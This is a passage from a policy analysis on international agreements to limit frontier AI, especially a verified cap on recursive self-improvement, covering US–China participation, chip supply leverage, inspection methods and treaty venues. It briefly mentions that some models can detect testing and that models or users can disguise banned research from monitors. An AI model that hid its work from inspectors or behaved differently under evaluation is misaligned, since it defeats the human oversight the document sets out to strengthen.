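The dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more useful. An AI pause could become harder to keep as chips accumulated, unlike the ozone agreement, which became easier to keep as substitutes improved.

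In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, governments will have more time to adapt to AI's effects, though not necessarily more time to negotiate a limit on its capabilities.

### If the United States and China stay out

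A limit on how capable AI may become does little unless it covers the developers closest to that limit, whereas a field that deminers have cleared in Croatia is safe whether or not Russia joins the landmine treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a pause by both countries would probably last only a couple of years without wider enforcement, because developers elsewhere would catch up.

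Gan is slightly more optimistic about a pause by one country. In the model, a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it catches up, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. But thirty countries without a leading developer have no such lead.

This objection applies less to limits on use. A government that keeps AI out of its own nuclear command system removes one source of danger even if others do not follow. Some proposed AI red lines limit use in this way. Others, such as a ban on building systems that can copy themselves without permission, restrict development and depend heavily on the countries that host the developers.

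Having few essential countries could also help. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. But with only two essential countries, either can defeat an agreement by refusing to join, whatever the voting rules.

Supporters of an agreement without the leading powers reply that other countries control things that developers need. The Netherlands, which signed the leaders' appeal, is home to ASML, the dominant maker of the machines that print advanced chips. A few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, make the chips. Governments could adapt the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and supply only developers that accept inspection, or keep uninspected models off their markets.

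That would take considerable courage, because many of these places depend on American trade or military protection. Some also want to compete. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Market rules also have a gap, because a company could follow them for the products it sells while improving an unreleased model internally. AI Safety Connect and its partners want safety requirements to cover internal use as well.

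Countries could also restrict what their researchers do. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. But such restrictions will have less effect as AI takes over more of the research.

Stigma is probably a weaker source of pressure. It has mostly discouraged governments from making and selling weapons they could do without, but the United States regards leadership in AI as a national interest. Donald Trump told the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Stigma may work better on individuals. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, penalties, stigma and lost investment would together cut such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

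Preparing rules for adoption after a crisis has a better precedent. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, so they already had a framework when they negotiated cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will for their treaty, but they want a text ready in case that changes. This is sensible, but it would be dangerous to wait for a crisis, because an AI disaster might be irreversible or might convince governments that they need more powerful systems to defend themselves.

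A deal between two powers could also expand later to include other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrain their use of blinding lasers in 1989, six years before the wider ban, although the first agreement may not have led to the second. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, because it lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. Scher and colleagues would similarly offer countries that joined an AI agreement access to computing infrastructure for permitted uses.

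American and Chinese officials are a long way from such a bargain. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. But neither country has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* explains. And if China's leaders think they are winning, they have less reason to trade their control over rare earths for a monitoring agreement they never asked for, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

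### A verified limit on self-improvement

AI Safety Connect and its partners left governments to work out the details of their proposed threshold on recursive self-improvement.

Drafters would first have to decide what counts as self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in the phrase refers to. A treaty could hardly ban AI that helps write code, given how much Anthropic already relies on it. The company said in May that its Claude models had written 80% of the code it merged. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to separate routine development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

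For autonomous weapons, Sauer would require human control over particular functions. An AI treaty could likewise require a named person to approve each large training run and each new line of research. But someone could approve a hundred experiments in a few minutes without properly reviewing them, as could also happen with weapons targets. Drafters might therefore add a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for research without review.

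Measuring compliance would be difficult too. In a November report on work that Anthropic had commissioned, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models had improved as much in a year as they would previously have done in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. Treaty inspectors would need to see such evidence, and companies would want guarantees that it would not reach their rivals.

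Inspectors could also test models for unexplained jumps in capability. Scher regards such a jump as a reason to investigate further, not proof of a violation, because developers cannot reliably predict how capable a model will be and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on AI research, including research done by AI. The best methods depend on who might cheat.

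| Possible violator | What inspectors could do | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared AI company | Review its code with AI tools and station auditors on site | US regulators have kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978 | Inspectors must know that they are seeing all the code |
| Someone using monitored chips | Scan what models are doing for signs of banned research | Companies already scan for misuse | Users or models can disguise the work |
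| A secret government project | Use intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections anywhere in a member state | No member has ever requested one |

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly if AI can already do most research when an agreement begins. Until AI can do that, a hidden project needs scarce experts, who might reveal it, as well as chips. Afterwards it needs only chips, so a limit on self-improvement would be easier to verify if governments adopted it early. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification hardware now, and reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves proposed on-site inspectors.

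The treaty would also need a way to end, since its supporters want a limit only until self-improvement is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared several arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when the whole agreement should lapse. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for resuming development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, two months less than under the landmine treaty. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would want time to respond if a non-member built one.

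The UN's existing AI bodies could not impose this limit, so governments would need a new mandate from one of the following.

| Venue | What it could do | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Open treaty negotiations by a vote | No single state, but the United States and China could stay away |
| Security Council | Bind all UN members | Any of the five permanent members |
| Ad hoc treaty process | Negotiate among willing states | Nobody, but the main developers' governments might not join |
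| US–China agreement | Bind both countries, then invite others | Either government |

The General Assembly might well vote for inspections, since only the United States and Paraguay opposed the appointment of its AI panel. But inspections are a much bigger commitment than a panel of experts, and a vote could not force a country that hasn't joined to open its data centres. Willing governments could instead draft common standards and pay for verification research, so that the United States and China would have something to adopt if they changed their minds. The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions of states, the US–China talks and the UN's own processes proceeding in parallel, and thinks the UN might eventually bring them together.

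### Which route do people favour?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges binding limits with robust enforcement, as do AI Safety Connect and the Future of Life Institute. Their best argument is that companies currently police themselves. António Guterres has asked for a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. China's government also wants the UN to have a central role, but it might not accept foreign inspectors.

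Others would start with the leading powers. In September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss the loss of human control despite their distrust. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Scher and colleagues would add binding limits through a treaty governed by a council, with the United States and China as its first members. Starting with these two countries is the most direct answer to the problem of absent powers, but it would give most of the world little say over rules that affect it.

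*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical advice without negotiating an arms control deal. The exchanges would focus on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls. Governments could begin immediately. Earlier cases give mixed evidence on whether this would lead to stronger commitments. The Vienna Convention's promises of research and cooperation were followed by binding cuts only two and a half years later. The CCW's guiding principles on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty after seven years.

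The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but is willing to discuss incidents with China. It has reasons to be wary of inspections, which Scher acknowledges could leak secrets or help a government suppress legitimate research. The United States would also give up more than most countries, because it leads the field. But the administration's position leaves open how to protect Americans if another country loses control of a powerful system.

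Kapoor and colleagues would make societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling them can be enough. They also criticise opponents of the AI industry who rely mainly on slowing its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species.

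Resilience has a practical advantage over a treaty, because a country can secure its hospitals' computers without agreement from the United States or China, much as a mine-affected country can clear its own fields. Resilience would probably help most against familiar dangers such as cyberattacks. Preparing for an AI system that keeps improving itself beyond anyone's control is harder, because nobody knows what it could do. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it, but in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' research papers. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position does not rule out a limit on self-improvement.
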